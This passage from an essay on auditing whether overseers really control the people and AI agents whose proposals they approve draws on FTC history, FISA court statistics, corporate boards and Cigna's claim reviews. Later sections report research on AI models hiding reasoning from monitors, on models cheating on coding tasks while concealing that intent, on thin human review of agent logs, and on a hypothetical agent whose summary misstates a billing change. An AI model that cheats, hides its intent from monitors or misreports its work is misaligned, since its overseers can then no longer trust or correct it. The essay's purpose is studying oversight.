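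In September 1979, senators publicly attacked the FTC in hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising proceeding and the most controversial investigations, and it gave itself a legislative veto over the commission's rules. Weingast and Moran thought that Congress had changed its mind, whereas many people thought it had finally noticed what the agency was doing. Most of the rulemaking that members criticised in 1979 had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 Congress was regularly scolding the commission for moving too slowly. The new subcommittee was reversing the old one's policy, and the FTC had too many proceedings under way to change course in time.

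They also mention Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in early 1977. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, the subcommittee's parent, and had written much of the legislation the FTC was now enforcing. He took over just as support for that kind of policy was disappearing.

This account explains the 1979 hearings well, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the FTC had been defying Congress for a decade. It gives less support to the claim that the FTC was anticipating Congress. An agency that watched its overseers closely should have started to retreat in 1977 or 1978, but as Weingast and Moran tell it, the FTC carried on until Congress punished it. That looks more like a commission that had agreed with the old subcommittee and kept the same beliefs after the members left. Weingast and Moran themselves call the activism of 1966–76 a "coordinated effort"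 between the two. Pertschuk's career is an obvious reason for the agreement, at least at the end of the period, since he had helped form the old committee's views.

Some evidence suggests that the commission did give ground. Ernest Gellhorn, writing in *Regulation* in 1980, thought it had been as flexible towards its critics as other agencies had, but had not received the same credit. Its proceedings also took years, so new preferences could have affected which ones it started long before any change was visible in the ones it finished.

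Another problem is that most of the subcommittee's move to the right came after the turnover that followed the 1976 election. The new subcommittee's average rating was still 57 in 1977, comfortably above the Senate's. A couple of later replacements could explain much of the fall, since replacing a senator rated 90 with one rated 10 would lower the average of a group of six by about 13 points. Otherwise the same senators must have started to vote differently. Wendell Ford of Kentucky became chairman in 1977, and if he was still chairman in 1979, turnover did not cause the 18-point fall in the chairman's rating.

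Finally, the estimates stop in 1976. Weingast and Moran used them to predict that a 31-point fall in ratings would drastically reduce the share of Truth-in-Lending cases. Data from after 1976 would have been an excellent test, because the model had not used them. But the 1979 clash with Congress can't confirm the prediction by itself, because it doesn't show that the share of these cases fell.

### Did the study measure the right things?

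In the 1982 exchange of letters in *Regulation*, Paul Chassy of Catholic University's law school doubted that ADA ratings were precise enough to show what a senator thought about the FTC. He cited Ford, who had a low rating but a good record on consumer protection and had firmly supported the commission. An error like this matters little in an average of fourteen senators, because other errors may cancel it out. It matters more in an average of six, and most of all when Ford is the chairman and the study uses his rating separately.

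Chassy also objected to the use of case counts. He attributed the drop in Robinson-Patman cases to Paul Rand Dixon's departure as FTC chairman, and the drop in consumer protection cases to a decision to write general rules instead of suing firms one at a time. If he was right about the second, the case mix could be misleading. Suppose an agency brings 100 consumer cases and 100 others, then replaces 60 of the consumer cases with three rules that bind whole industries. The consumer share falls from 50% to 29% (40 of 140), even though the agency may now be doing more for consumers.

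The FTC's shift to rulemaking was large. Timothy Muris, a legal scholar who later chaired the commission, reports in *Rules Without Reason* that it began sixteen major rulemaking proceedings within fifteen months of a 1975 law that confirmed its power to make such rules. It began three more by the end of 1978, and only one important one after that. Muris attributed the early rush to enthusiasm. The estimates that end in 1976 cover the whole period of this rush, but a count of cases leaves out the rulemaking proceedings.

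Most of the later slowdown came too early to support Weingast and Moran. The FTC did start fewer rules as the subcommittee became more hostile, but the first fifteen months ended in the spring of 1976, before the election that changed the subcommittee. A simpler explanation is that sixteen big proceedings had kept the staff busy. Only five of the first nineteen had produced final rules by the time Muris wrote.

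Four years later the dispute moved to the journal that had published the full study. Muris (1986) discussed the extent of congressional control in a six-page comment, *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission*, and Weingast and Moran (1986) replied in the same issue with *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*. The extent matters because a subcommittee could influence which small cases the FTC brought and still have little say over the few large proceedings in dispute.

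Katzmann, whose letter appeared alongside Chassy's, thought the study left out the agency's internal workings. Its lawyers and economists disagreed about which cases to bring, and their professional habits affected the result. Weingast and Moran accepted that these factors mattered but asked how they could explain a mix of cases that changed from year to year. That's a fair question if an agency's internal workings stay much the same, but at the FTC new chairmen arrived and the staff changed with them.

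### Which principal was the FTC following?

Presidents choose FTC commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. The political scientist Terry Moe made this central to his 1987 critique. According to the student notes on it at adambrown.info, whose owner warns that he can't vouch for their accuracy, Moe described the old FTC as a source of jobs for politicians' friends. Nobody expected it to do much. After the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's group published a critical report, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen to clean up the commission. They dismissed the patronage staff and turned it into an active defender of consumers. Congress played little part, and many members resisted because they were losing valuable jobs they could hand out.

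Chassy had made a similar point five years earlier, writing that the FTC had its most activist staff in recent memory under Nixon's appointees and that its Republican leaders themselves lobbied for the new consumer laws. Weingast and Moran replied that the subcommittee wanted energetic officials, which was why Congress had encouraged them. They may be right, but that doesn't show that the subcommittee caused the change. If Nixon's chairmen would have brought the same cases under a less liberal subcommittee, the effect of the president's appointments would look like the senators' influence in a study that included only the subcommittee's ratings.

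According to the notes, Moe's wider objection was that an agency answers to many principals at once, including the committees, each whole chamber, the White House and its budget office, and factions among the agency's own staff. Katzmann complained more narrowly that the study ignored the House of Representatives. When several principals want roughly the same thing, proposals that follow one will appear to follow all of them. To find out which one matters, the auditor needs a period when they wanted different things.

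For the FTC, the period from 1977 to 1979 comes close. President Carter had appointed Pertschuk, an activist, as chairman while the subcommittee was turning against activism. For about two years the commission acted more in line with its chairman's views than with the subcommittee's. That fits Moe's account better than Weingast and Moran's, but it is only one episode, and the proceedings already under way would have made any chairman slow to change course. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 1935 that Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy (Crane 2015, *Debunking Humphrey's Executor*), so a president in the 1970s could choose the FTC's leaders but couldn't threaten to fire them for disagreeing with him.

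Moe also doubted that Congress had threats strong enough for the FTC to anticipate. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly would make it enforce even less, and new legislation is hard to pass. The events of 1979–80 partly answer him, because Congress did pass a law. According to the law-review analysis *FTC Improvements Act of 1980*, many of the law's restrictions lasted only until 30 September 1982, when the Act's funding authorisation ran out. Still, the law needed a majority in each chamber, which six senators couldn't supply, so the hostility must have spread well beyond the subcommittee.

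Katzmann suggested that it might have spread because business lobbyists had become more skilful, people across the political spectrum had lost patience with the FTC, and the public had less faith in government intervention. Pertschuk (1981), in a lecture, blamed the 1980 law on political efforts by business. He had his own reputation to defend, but lobbying could have changed the views of senators who kept their seats. That would also explain ratings that fell after the turnover. If so, Congress still caused the FTC's retreat, but the change in the subcommittee's membership mattered less than Weingast and Moran believed.

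Voters could also have influenced both the subcommittee and the FTC in the earlier period. Weingast and Moran wrote that members of Congress judge an agency by listening to constituents, which gives officials a nearly perfect guide to what Congress will accept. But officials who listen to the same constituents might bring consumer cases simply because the public wants them. The subcommittee's ratings and the FTC's cases would then rise together even if no official was thinking about the subcommittee.

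### How much of the finding survives?

The statistics are also in doubt. According to the notes on Moe, he called the FTC results spurious and gave many details. According to the Wikisum notes, the 1983 analysis had serious problems, and its authors redid it with Randall Calvert in a paper published in 1986. Moe's 1987 criticism also covered the work with Calvert, so the new version had not ended the argument.

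Part of the difficulty is that thirteen years give only thirteen values of the subcommittee's average rating, however many cases the FTC brought. Much else changed over those years, including the law. Congress passed the Truth-in-Lending Act in 1968, so the FTC could not have brought Truth-in-Lending cases at the start of the period. An analyst who treats the absence of earlier cases as the FTC's choice will mistake the effect of the new law for a response to the subcommittee.

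The claim that the FTC defied Congress throughout the 1970s now looks weak, and Katzmann's letter had also rejected it. The link between ratings and cases runs in the direction that a theory of congressional influence predicts, though disputes over the statistics make it unwise to rely on its size. The study does not establish that the FTC chose its cases because it feared the subcommittee. The FTC's agreement with the senators, the president's appointments and public opinion could each have produced a similar pattern, and the study did not separate these explanations from fear.

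Later writers were sometimes more confident. *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control* (Shughart, Tollison and Goff, 1986) cites Weingast and Moran among those who have shown that the make-up of oversight committees influences agencies' initiatives. Crane concludes from research in political science and economics that the FTC tends to comply with Congress. But the new data in Crane's essay are about how the commission enforces the law, mostly through negotiated settlements, so they don't test again whom it obeys.

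By contrast, Feinstein (2019) used data on committee oversight hearings and found that independent agencies, the group to which the FTC belongs, appear more independent of Congress as well as of the president. This finding should lower our confidence that the FTC's experience was typical, but it isn't conclusive. A lack of attention in hearings is ambiguous evidence, which is why Weingast and Moran looked at cases.

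### When the positions are too vague

The test fails if the principal's stated positions are so broad that almost any proposal would fit them. The FTC's basic law forbids "unfair" methods of competition and "unfair and deceptive" trade practices. In 1979 the *National Journal* wrote that the commission had gone far beyond what Congress had told it to do, while Weingast and Moran argued that it was doing what Congress wanted. The wording of the law would not have settled the disagreement. ADA ratings were more useful in this respect, because a senator could score badly on them.

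Suppose the manager's written policy is that travel should be "reasonable and good for the business". Scorers read 50 real requests and decide that 48 comply. Before relying on this result, the auditor should slip in another 50 requests that he wrote himself, all for things the manager had told him she would hate. If the scorers decide that 45 of those also comply, the policy hardly distinguishes what she wants from what she doesn't, and he needs to ask her about spending amounts.

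A vague policy can also make staff appear to be following her when they are leading her. They can justify a request for more conferences as good for the business and a request for fewer as reasonable. She may come to describe her own position in the words of their last request. The auditor can detect this only if he has a dated record of what she wanted before she read that request.

### When the proposal repeats her words

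Even when the principal's position is clear, an auditor can be misled if he relies on how staff describe their own requests. Suppose a manager insists on "the lowest suitable fare". An employee who wants to fly with his favourite airline writes that he has chosen the lowest suitable fare, but he has counted only departures between 9:00 and 9:15 as suitable. The request matches the manager's wording, so the auditor would have to look up the other flights that day to discover that one was half the price.

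The FTC study may have a version of this problem, because it counted cases by the law they fell under. A case against one shop for a missing credit notice counted the same as a case against a national lender. A commission that wanted to look sympathetic to consumer activists could have brought many small Truth-in-Lending cases while helping few borrowers.

The risk is greater when an AI agent writes the proposal, because it has the principal's instructions and can easily restate them. Suppose someone asks an agent to simplify a company's billing code without changing what customers pay. The agent submits new code and, in its summary, describes it as a simplification that leaves customers' bills unchanged. But the old code rounded each line of an invoice to the nearest cent, and the new code always rounds up. That adds about half a cent per line on average, so a company with 200,000 invoice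 lines a month would overcharge its customers by about $1,000 a month. The agent may not have intended this, and its summary could be an honest description of what it was trying to do.

A scorer who read only the summary would give the proposal full marks for following the instruction. To score the effects, the auditor should hide the summary and run both versions of the code on last month's invoices. For travel, he should hide the justification and compare the price, the dates and the alternatives. This is slower than reading the summary, and some effects won't appear for months, so he may have to check only a random sample of proposals. If the sample scores well on wording and badly on effects, the proposer has learned how the principal talks, but the auditor still has no evidence that her preferences control what the proposer does.

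## Do proposals change before the formal decision because of the principal?

When a request suits the manager, her staff may have written it that way from the start, or she may have sent back an earlier version. The finished request looks the same in both cases. An auditor who also has the drafts can see what changed between them and sometimes find out why.

Suppose her staff write 1,000 draft requests in a year. They drop 60 because they expect her to refuse them, and another 40 after she asks a question they can't answer. She asks for changes to 180 of the remaining 900, her staff make them, and she signs all 900. Her veto rate is zero, but her staff changed or dropped 280 of the 1,000 drafts because of her.

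In 220 of those cases she had said something first, which suggests that she was reading. The 60 drafts that staff dropped unprompted say nothing about that, because staff would also drop them for a manager who had quietly stopped reading. They are the hardest to count, too, since people rarely keep a draft they have decided not to send. To find all 280, the auditor would need records that few offices keep:

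- every dated version of a request, starting with the first complete draft
- the drafts that staff abandoned or withdrew
- the manager's questions and comments, including those she made by phone
- a note, written at the time, of who prompted each change

Even with these records, a change that follows her question may have another cause, such as a hotel lowering its prices. The auditor can compare the drafts she questioned with similar drafts she left alone. If 30% of the questioned drafts became cheaper and so did 28% of the others, her questions probably had little effect on price. Questions that lead to no changes are even weaker evidence of influence. A manager who asks "is this necessary?" about everything and always accepts "yes" adds a step to the process without changing the proposals.

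### A court that approves more than 99% of applications

Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have published some of these numbers. The court rules on government applications to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents. Its eleven federal judges take turns on duty and normally hear only the government's side. For years, press reports put the approval rate above 99%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

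Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, explained in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the 99% figure was misleading because it covered only final applications. The government usually sends the court a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that lists any weaknesses. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's provisional view. The government can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or give up. It files a signed final version only after this review.

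The government usually knows which way the judge is leaning before it asks for a formal ruling, and it has little reason to file an application it expects to lose.

Walton reported that 24.4% of matters submitted between July and September 2013 changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The figure excluded corrections of typing errors but included changes to the information the government supplied as well as to the powers the court granted, so an extra paragraph of evidence could count as much as a shorter surveillance period.

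The court had only just started counting, and it was counting its own work while senators were asking about it. Walton believed the three months were typical but promised to tell Congress if later data suggested otherwise. He also warned that much of the contact was informal, so whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". An outside auditor would want to see the drafts. Some of the record exists, because the court keeps its lawyers' analyses and the judges' notes for when the government applies to renew an order.

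James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021, has since given a similar figure. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that he told a privacy conference the government has to modify about 20% of applications before judges approve them. He said judges had asked how the government knew that the target, and not his wife, would be using a computer, or that a contact wasn't innocent. A judge who asks such questions has presumably read the application, although Boasberg chose the examples himself.

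### One year, counted two ways

In 2015 Congress required the federal courts to publish yearly figures of their own, which appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Justice Department (2026) gave both its own count and the courts' count for 2025 in a letter to Congress:

| 2025 | Justice Department's count (final applications) | Courts' count (proposed applications) |
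|---|---|---|
| Applications | 250 | 257 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | not given | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

The Justice Department counted 3% of applications as modified by the court, but the courts counted 39% as modified or refused at least in part. The 250 applications in one column all asked for electronic surveillance, while the 257 in the other include a few for physical searches alone. That small difference can't explain the gap. Most of the changes happened before the final filing.

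The three full denials are probably applications that the government never filed in final form. It filed 254 final applications of all kinds, three fewer than the 257 in the courts' count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says in its report for 2024 that it counts a draft as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge would not grant it as proposed. A count of formal refusals would miss such withdrawals.

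The same report's definition of a modified order covers changes such as shortening the surveillance, changing the description of the target, demanding extra reports, or altering the rules that limit what agencies may keep about Americans. It leaves out cases where the government only added facts in answer to the court's questions. Walton's figure included those cases, so a court that behaved exactly as it had in 2013 would now report a lower rate.

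In 2024 the court modified or partly denied about 26% of the surveillance and search applications it decided. In 2025 it modified or denied 39%. The increase may mean that judges became stricter and took firmer control, but the government's drafts may also have become worse, or its cases harder. If the drafts got worse, the court made more corrections because the government did less to anticipate its objections.

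A revision rate well above zero is good evidence that the judges are examining applications. A low rate is as ambiguous as an absence of vetoes, because government lawyers may have learned what the judges require.

A change in counting method can also look like a change in behaviour. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part during 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly 40 years before. Some of that jump probably came from the new method, because for most of those 40 years the published figures covered only final applications, and the public had no way to know how many drafts the government had dropped.

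### The comparison with ordinary wiretaps

Walton pointed out in a footnote that judges refuse ordinary wiretaps, the kind police and prosecutors use in criminal cases, even less often. Between 2008 and 2012, courts declined to authorise only five of 13,593 applications, or about one in 2,700. In *The Data on FISA Warrants*, Brenner (2013) complained that journalists had ignored this comparison, which he thought made the surveillance court look tough. As a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, Brenner knew the process well but was hardly neutral.

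The comparison shows that a near-perfect approval rate isn't unique to a secret court. It doesn't show which court is stricter, because Walton also wrote that other federal courts handle wiretap applications in much the same way, with drafts and informal discussion before the final version. The surveillance court is more lenient if judges revise 40% of ordinary applications before approving them, but much stricter if they revise 2%. Brenner asked how many ordinary warrants judges modify before granting them, but had no figure.

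Ordinary wiretap applications are also more likely to be challenged later, because few targets of foreign intelligence surveillance ever learn they were watched. A defendant who learns of an ordinary wiretap can challenge it before trial, which gives prosecutors a reason to be careful regardless of how closely the first judge reads the application.

### How a court can revise many applications and still approve false ones

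The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) examined the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. A different judge approved each of the four applications, an original and three renewals.

The early history of this case would have reassured an auditor looking for redrafts. In August 2016 government lawyers decided that the evidence against Page was too thin, and the FBI held back. It tried again in September after receiving reports from Christopher Steele, whom a research firm had hired to investigate Trump's links with Russia. A senior Justice Department lawyer kept asking whether Steele's work was politically biased, and his colleagues added a footnote about the possible bias. More officials than usual read the application before anyone signed it.

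The inspector general nevertheless found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and ten further significant errors in the renewals. One omission concerned Page's past dealings with another US agency. The lawyer drafting the application had asked the FBI agent on the case about those dealings. The agent wrongly replied that the relationship was "dated" and didn't matter, and the judges had no reason to ask again. The month before, the other agency had told the FBI that Page had been its approved contact from 2008 to 2013, a period that overlapped with some of the Russian contacts the FBI was citing against him.

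In January 2017 the FBI also learned information from Steele's main source that raised significant questions about the reliability of his reports. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the second and third renewal applications omitted this information. It found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance of Page, so the failure could have happened without anyone intending to deceive the court.

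In December 2019, the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote in the order *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* that the FBI's conduct was "antithetical" to its heightened duty of candour and cast doubt on its other applications. The court later noted that it had approved the four applications separately. The renewals gave it three more chances to find the errors, but each time it relied on the same people for the facts.

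Frequent revision and serious error can coexist because a judge catches some faults far more easily than others. Suppose 100 applications arrive. Twenty-five have a fault visible on the page, such as a gap in the argument, and ten others contain a false statement that reads well. A careful judge might correct all 25 visible faults and miss all ten false statements. The court would then report a revision rate of 25%. In the earlier equation, c is close to 1 for visible faults and close to 0 for false statements. Reading more slowly wouldn't help much, because the evidence that would expose a false statement is in the FBI's files. Asking for more information could make things worse if nobody checks the new facts.

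The Page case was politically unusual, so the inspector general looked at others. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reports an initial review of 29 approved applications from eight FBI offices. FBI agents must keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. The FBI couldn't find four of the files. The auditors found apparent errors or inadequately supported statements in all 25 of the others, an average of about 20 per application.

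Horowitz's staff checked only whether the file supported each statement, so the 20 problems were not necessarily falsehoods. The staff did not judge how serious the problems were. They also chose the 29 applications by judgement from more than 700, so the results may not represent the rest. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General later reported that the department had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. These figures are much less alarming, but the department was judging errors in applications it had helped prepare.

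The FBI and the Justice Department had already been checking some approved applications. Horowitz found that their reviews of 42 applications had turned up about 390 problems, even though the local offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine and had time to collect documents. FBI headquarters had not used the results to look for a pattern. To find false statements, an auditor would have to choose applications without warning and trace their facts to the original sources, rather than just count redrafts.

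Unrecorded conduct is even harder to find. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* describes press reports of an unpublished March 2026 ruling on a programme that collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection, which would count as an approval in a table of final decisions. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet listed the FBI's compliance rate for searches of Americans as 98.9%. That figure may omit the filtered searches if analysts kept no record of them.

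### Boards that see one option

A proposer can also limit what the principal reviews by choosing which options to present. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, but they asked for more information or an update on 8% and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information or an update, took some initiative, or did not vote with the chief executive at least once.

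The 2.5% and the 63% can both be right because a meeting covers several issues. A board with a 15% chance of intervening on each item will intervene at least once in about 62% of six-item meetings. An auditor should therefore check whether a percentage refers to items or to meetings before judging whether it is high.

These figures make it unlikely that the directors approve everything in silence, but they don't show how much the directors changed. A request for an update may lead to a better plan, or only to a report that nobody reads. To find out, the auditor would have to follow each request through later meetings and check whether management revised its plan.

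Boards saw only one alternative on 99% of issues. For example, management may have compared five factory sites and presented the one it knew the directors would like. It may equally have presented the site it preferred and left out a cheaper one, which would put the directors in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters. Minutes can't distinguish these cases because they only record what happens after management has made its choice. The auditor needs the internal papers that compared the five sites.

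Minutes are also summaries written by someone at the company, and a tactful secretary may reduce an argument to "the board discussed the matter". Directors of partly state-owned companies may behave differently from other directors, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to boards in general, though the method is easier to transfer.

### What ministers leave out of a bill

The British government rarely loses a vote in the House of Commons, but Russell and Cowley (2016), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, disputed many observers' conclusion that Parliament therefore has little influence on policy. Their evidence came from four large research projects covering thousands of votes and proposed amendments, many committee recommendations and hundreds of interviews.

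Counting amendments by who formally proposes them can understate Parliament's influence. Ministers propose most of the amendments that pass, so the government appears to be only revising its own work. But when researchers traced amendments back through earlier debates, they found that many of the government's substantial changes responded to pressure from members of Parliament. For example, a member may propose an amendment and withdraw it when the minister promises to reconsider, and the minister may then introduce a similar one a few weeks later. The official record lists these as a withdrawn amendment and a successful government amendment.

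Russell and Cowley also argued that Parliament affects bills before they are published because, while drafting, ministers and officials consider what members will accept. This is an example of Friedrich's rule, and it happens too early to show up in amendments. The evidence comes largely from interviews with people involved.

Interviews can uncover ideas that never became drafts, which the surveillance court's statistics and board minutes cannot. But memory is selective, so an official may credit Parliament with stopping an idea that the Treasury had already killed, or may overlook everyday adjustments, as Sir Eyre Crowe did. The answers also depend on the question. "When did Parliament force you to change course?" will bring up defeats, while "What did you leave out because of Parliament?" may bring up changes officials made without being forced. An auditor could put the second question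 to several officials separately and look for a memo from the time that supports their answers. This would provide good examples of anticipation, but no reliable estimate of how often it happens.

### What the drafting logs of AI agents could add

An AI agent can leave a far better record than a minister does. Software can save and timestamp every version of the agent's work, every command it tried and every comment from the reviewer. The auditor can then count the drafts the agent abandoned. For the agent that rewrote a company's billing code, he could check whether an early version rounded invoices correctly and what happened just before the agent changed it.

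He can also restore the agent to the same starting point and repeat a task with one thing changed, which would be impossible with staff. Suppose he runs 200 tasks twice on a test system, telling the agent both times that the reviewer dislikes code without tests. In one set of runs she can reject the work, and in the other she can only read it afterwards. If the agent writes tests in 90% of the runs with a veto and 60% of the runs without one, the veto probably has an effect beyond the agent's wish to please her. Agents vary from run to run, so he should also repeat some tasks with nothing changed. An agent that realises it is in a test may also behave differently in real work.

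The reasoning that many agents write out before they act may omit why a draft changed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. So the auditor can't conclude that the reviewer had no influence just because an agent's reasoning never mentions her.

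However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble concealing their aims when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. An agent might therefore adopt a reviewer's favourite style without mentioning her, but an elaborate plan to get a bad change past her would be more likely to show up in its written reasoning.

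Training can make an agent's reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing down that intention. A company could accidentally create similar pressure by training an agent on approvals from reviewers who see its reasoning.

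Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The auditor can still use stated reasons as leads and check them by rerunning the task. If an agent writes that it kept a change short because the reviewer dislikes long ones, the auditor can tell it that the reviewer prefers long ones and see what it submits. If the new change is just as short, the reviewer's preference was probably not the reason.

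## What does the time a reviewer spends per item show?

Few offices keep the drafts they abandon, but approval software usually records when a manager opened a request and when she signed it. These times bear directly on c, the chance that the manager catches an objectionable request, because she can't catch a problem in a request she hasn't had time to read.

### The capacity check

The auditor multiplies the number of items by the shortest time anyone would need to read one, and compares the result with the time the reviewer had. Suppose an engineer approves 400 actions a day by an AI agent, and it takes at least 45 seconds to read an action well enough to understand what it would do. Reading all of them would take at least five hours. If her calendar and the software's log show that she had only one hour, she read at most 80 of the 400. Unless something helps her pick out the dangerous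 actions, her chance of catching any given one is at most 20%.

The auditor should choose a minimum time per item that favours the reviewer. He can time a few colleagues who know the work and use the time of the fastest one who can still say afterwards what the action would have done. If the reviewer had too few hours to review the items even at that speed, she will find it hard to dispute the result. He should count fifty identical requests as one item, and add the hours of any assistant who reads on the reviewer's behalf. He should be wary of measuring the gap between one approval and the next, because a manager who spends an hour reading a batch and then signs all of it in ten seconds will look careless in the log.

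### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match, the system sends it to one of the company's doctors, who signs a refusal to pay. The doctor is the principal here, although she is approving a denial. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which is about long enough for an adult to read five words silently.

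The capacity check works even without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours, so she had 9.5 seconds for each claim if she did nothing else. Spending one minute on each would have taken her more than 2,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. None of this explains how one person could have examined 121,000 patient files in 320 hours. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, and that making doctors do so would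 be an "administrative hassle".

Muney's defence was that the list finds claims Cigna has a right to refuse. If he is right, the company used its medical judgement once, when it wrote the list, and the doctors' signatures added nothing. The review times show that the doctors could not have noticed when the list was wrong about a particular patient, though they don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

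### How much AI agent activity people read

Companies that build AI agents have so much to review that people see only a tiny share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic use large numbers of agents for their own research and programming. Other AI models monitor the records of what these agents do and pass some of those records to staff.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of coding work over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts that went to people. That is between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total. OpenAI's own staff triggered many of the alerts by deliberately provoking the agents, so people saw even fewer ordinary cases.

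Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) worked out a similar figure for Anthropic in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. Staff read about 50, or at most one in a million of the total. These figures cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

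Reviewing 50 million records at five minutes each would take about 104,000 people a 40-hour week. Even the 100,000 flagged records would take about 208 people. Neither company claims to read everything, so failing this check doesn't contradict what either has said, but it does mean that c depends almost entirely on how well the software chooses which records people see.

Suppose the monitors flag 90% of the bad records, an automatic filter passes half of those to a reviewer, and she recognises 80% of the ones she reads. Then c is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, even though she reads only one record in a million. If the filter instead picked 50 of the 100,000 flagged records at random, she would read the same number of records, but c would be about 0.04%.

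Little public evidence shows which of these is closer to the truth. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every problem that employees separately reported, which is encouraging but covers only problems that somebody noticed. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing company, quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human steps. They also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

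The percentages also leave out ordinary supervision, such as an engineer reading the code her agent wrote, because they count only records that reached a safety reviewer.

A sudden burst of flags would make things worse. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, staff would need almost two years to clear them, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

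### Why long reading times prove less

A very short time can rule out review, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may be reading carefully, looking at the wrong thing or doing something else. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which the check missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

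Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The clock ran for the whole task, including the repair, so this is weaker support for using reading times than it looks. If someone found the defect after five minutes and took another five to fix it, the recorded time would be ten minutes. Some of the difference is therefore repair time, and we can't tell how much.

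The people who missed defects had also made an effort to find them. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 tasks those extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero and wasn't. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

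Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A beginner may therefore fix fewer defects in ten minutes than an advanced programmer does in five.

Reviewers mostly didn't know when they had read badly. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed silent defect (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch, but these measures didn't reliably identify failures either. Some eye movements differed between successes and failures across the whole group, but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, those differences disappeared or, in one case, reversed. The heart and breathing measures didn't separate success from failure.

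Time was more useful when the researchers compared each person with themselves. Participants felt they had been more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than usual, and they also rated their thoroughness higher for the defects they caught. People who generally rated themselves highly were not measurably more thorough than others. An auditor should therefore compare the time a manager spends on a request with that manager's usual time, not with other managers' times.

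Reading time is no help at all in detecting capture, because a captured manager may read every request with care.

### Approval fatigue

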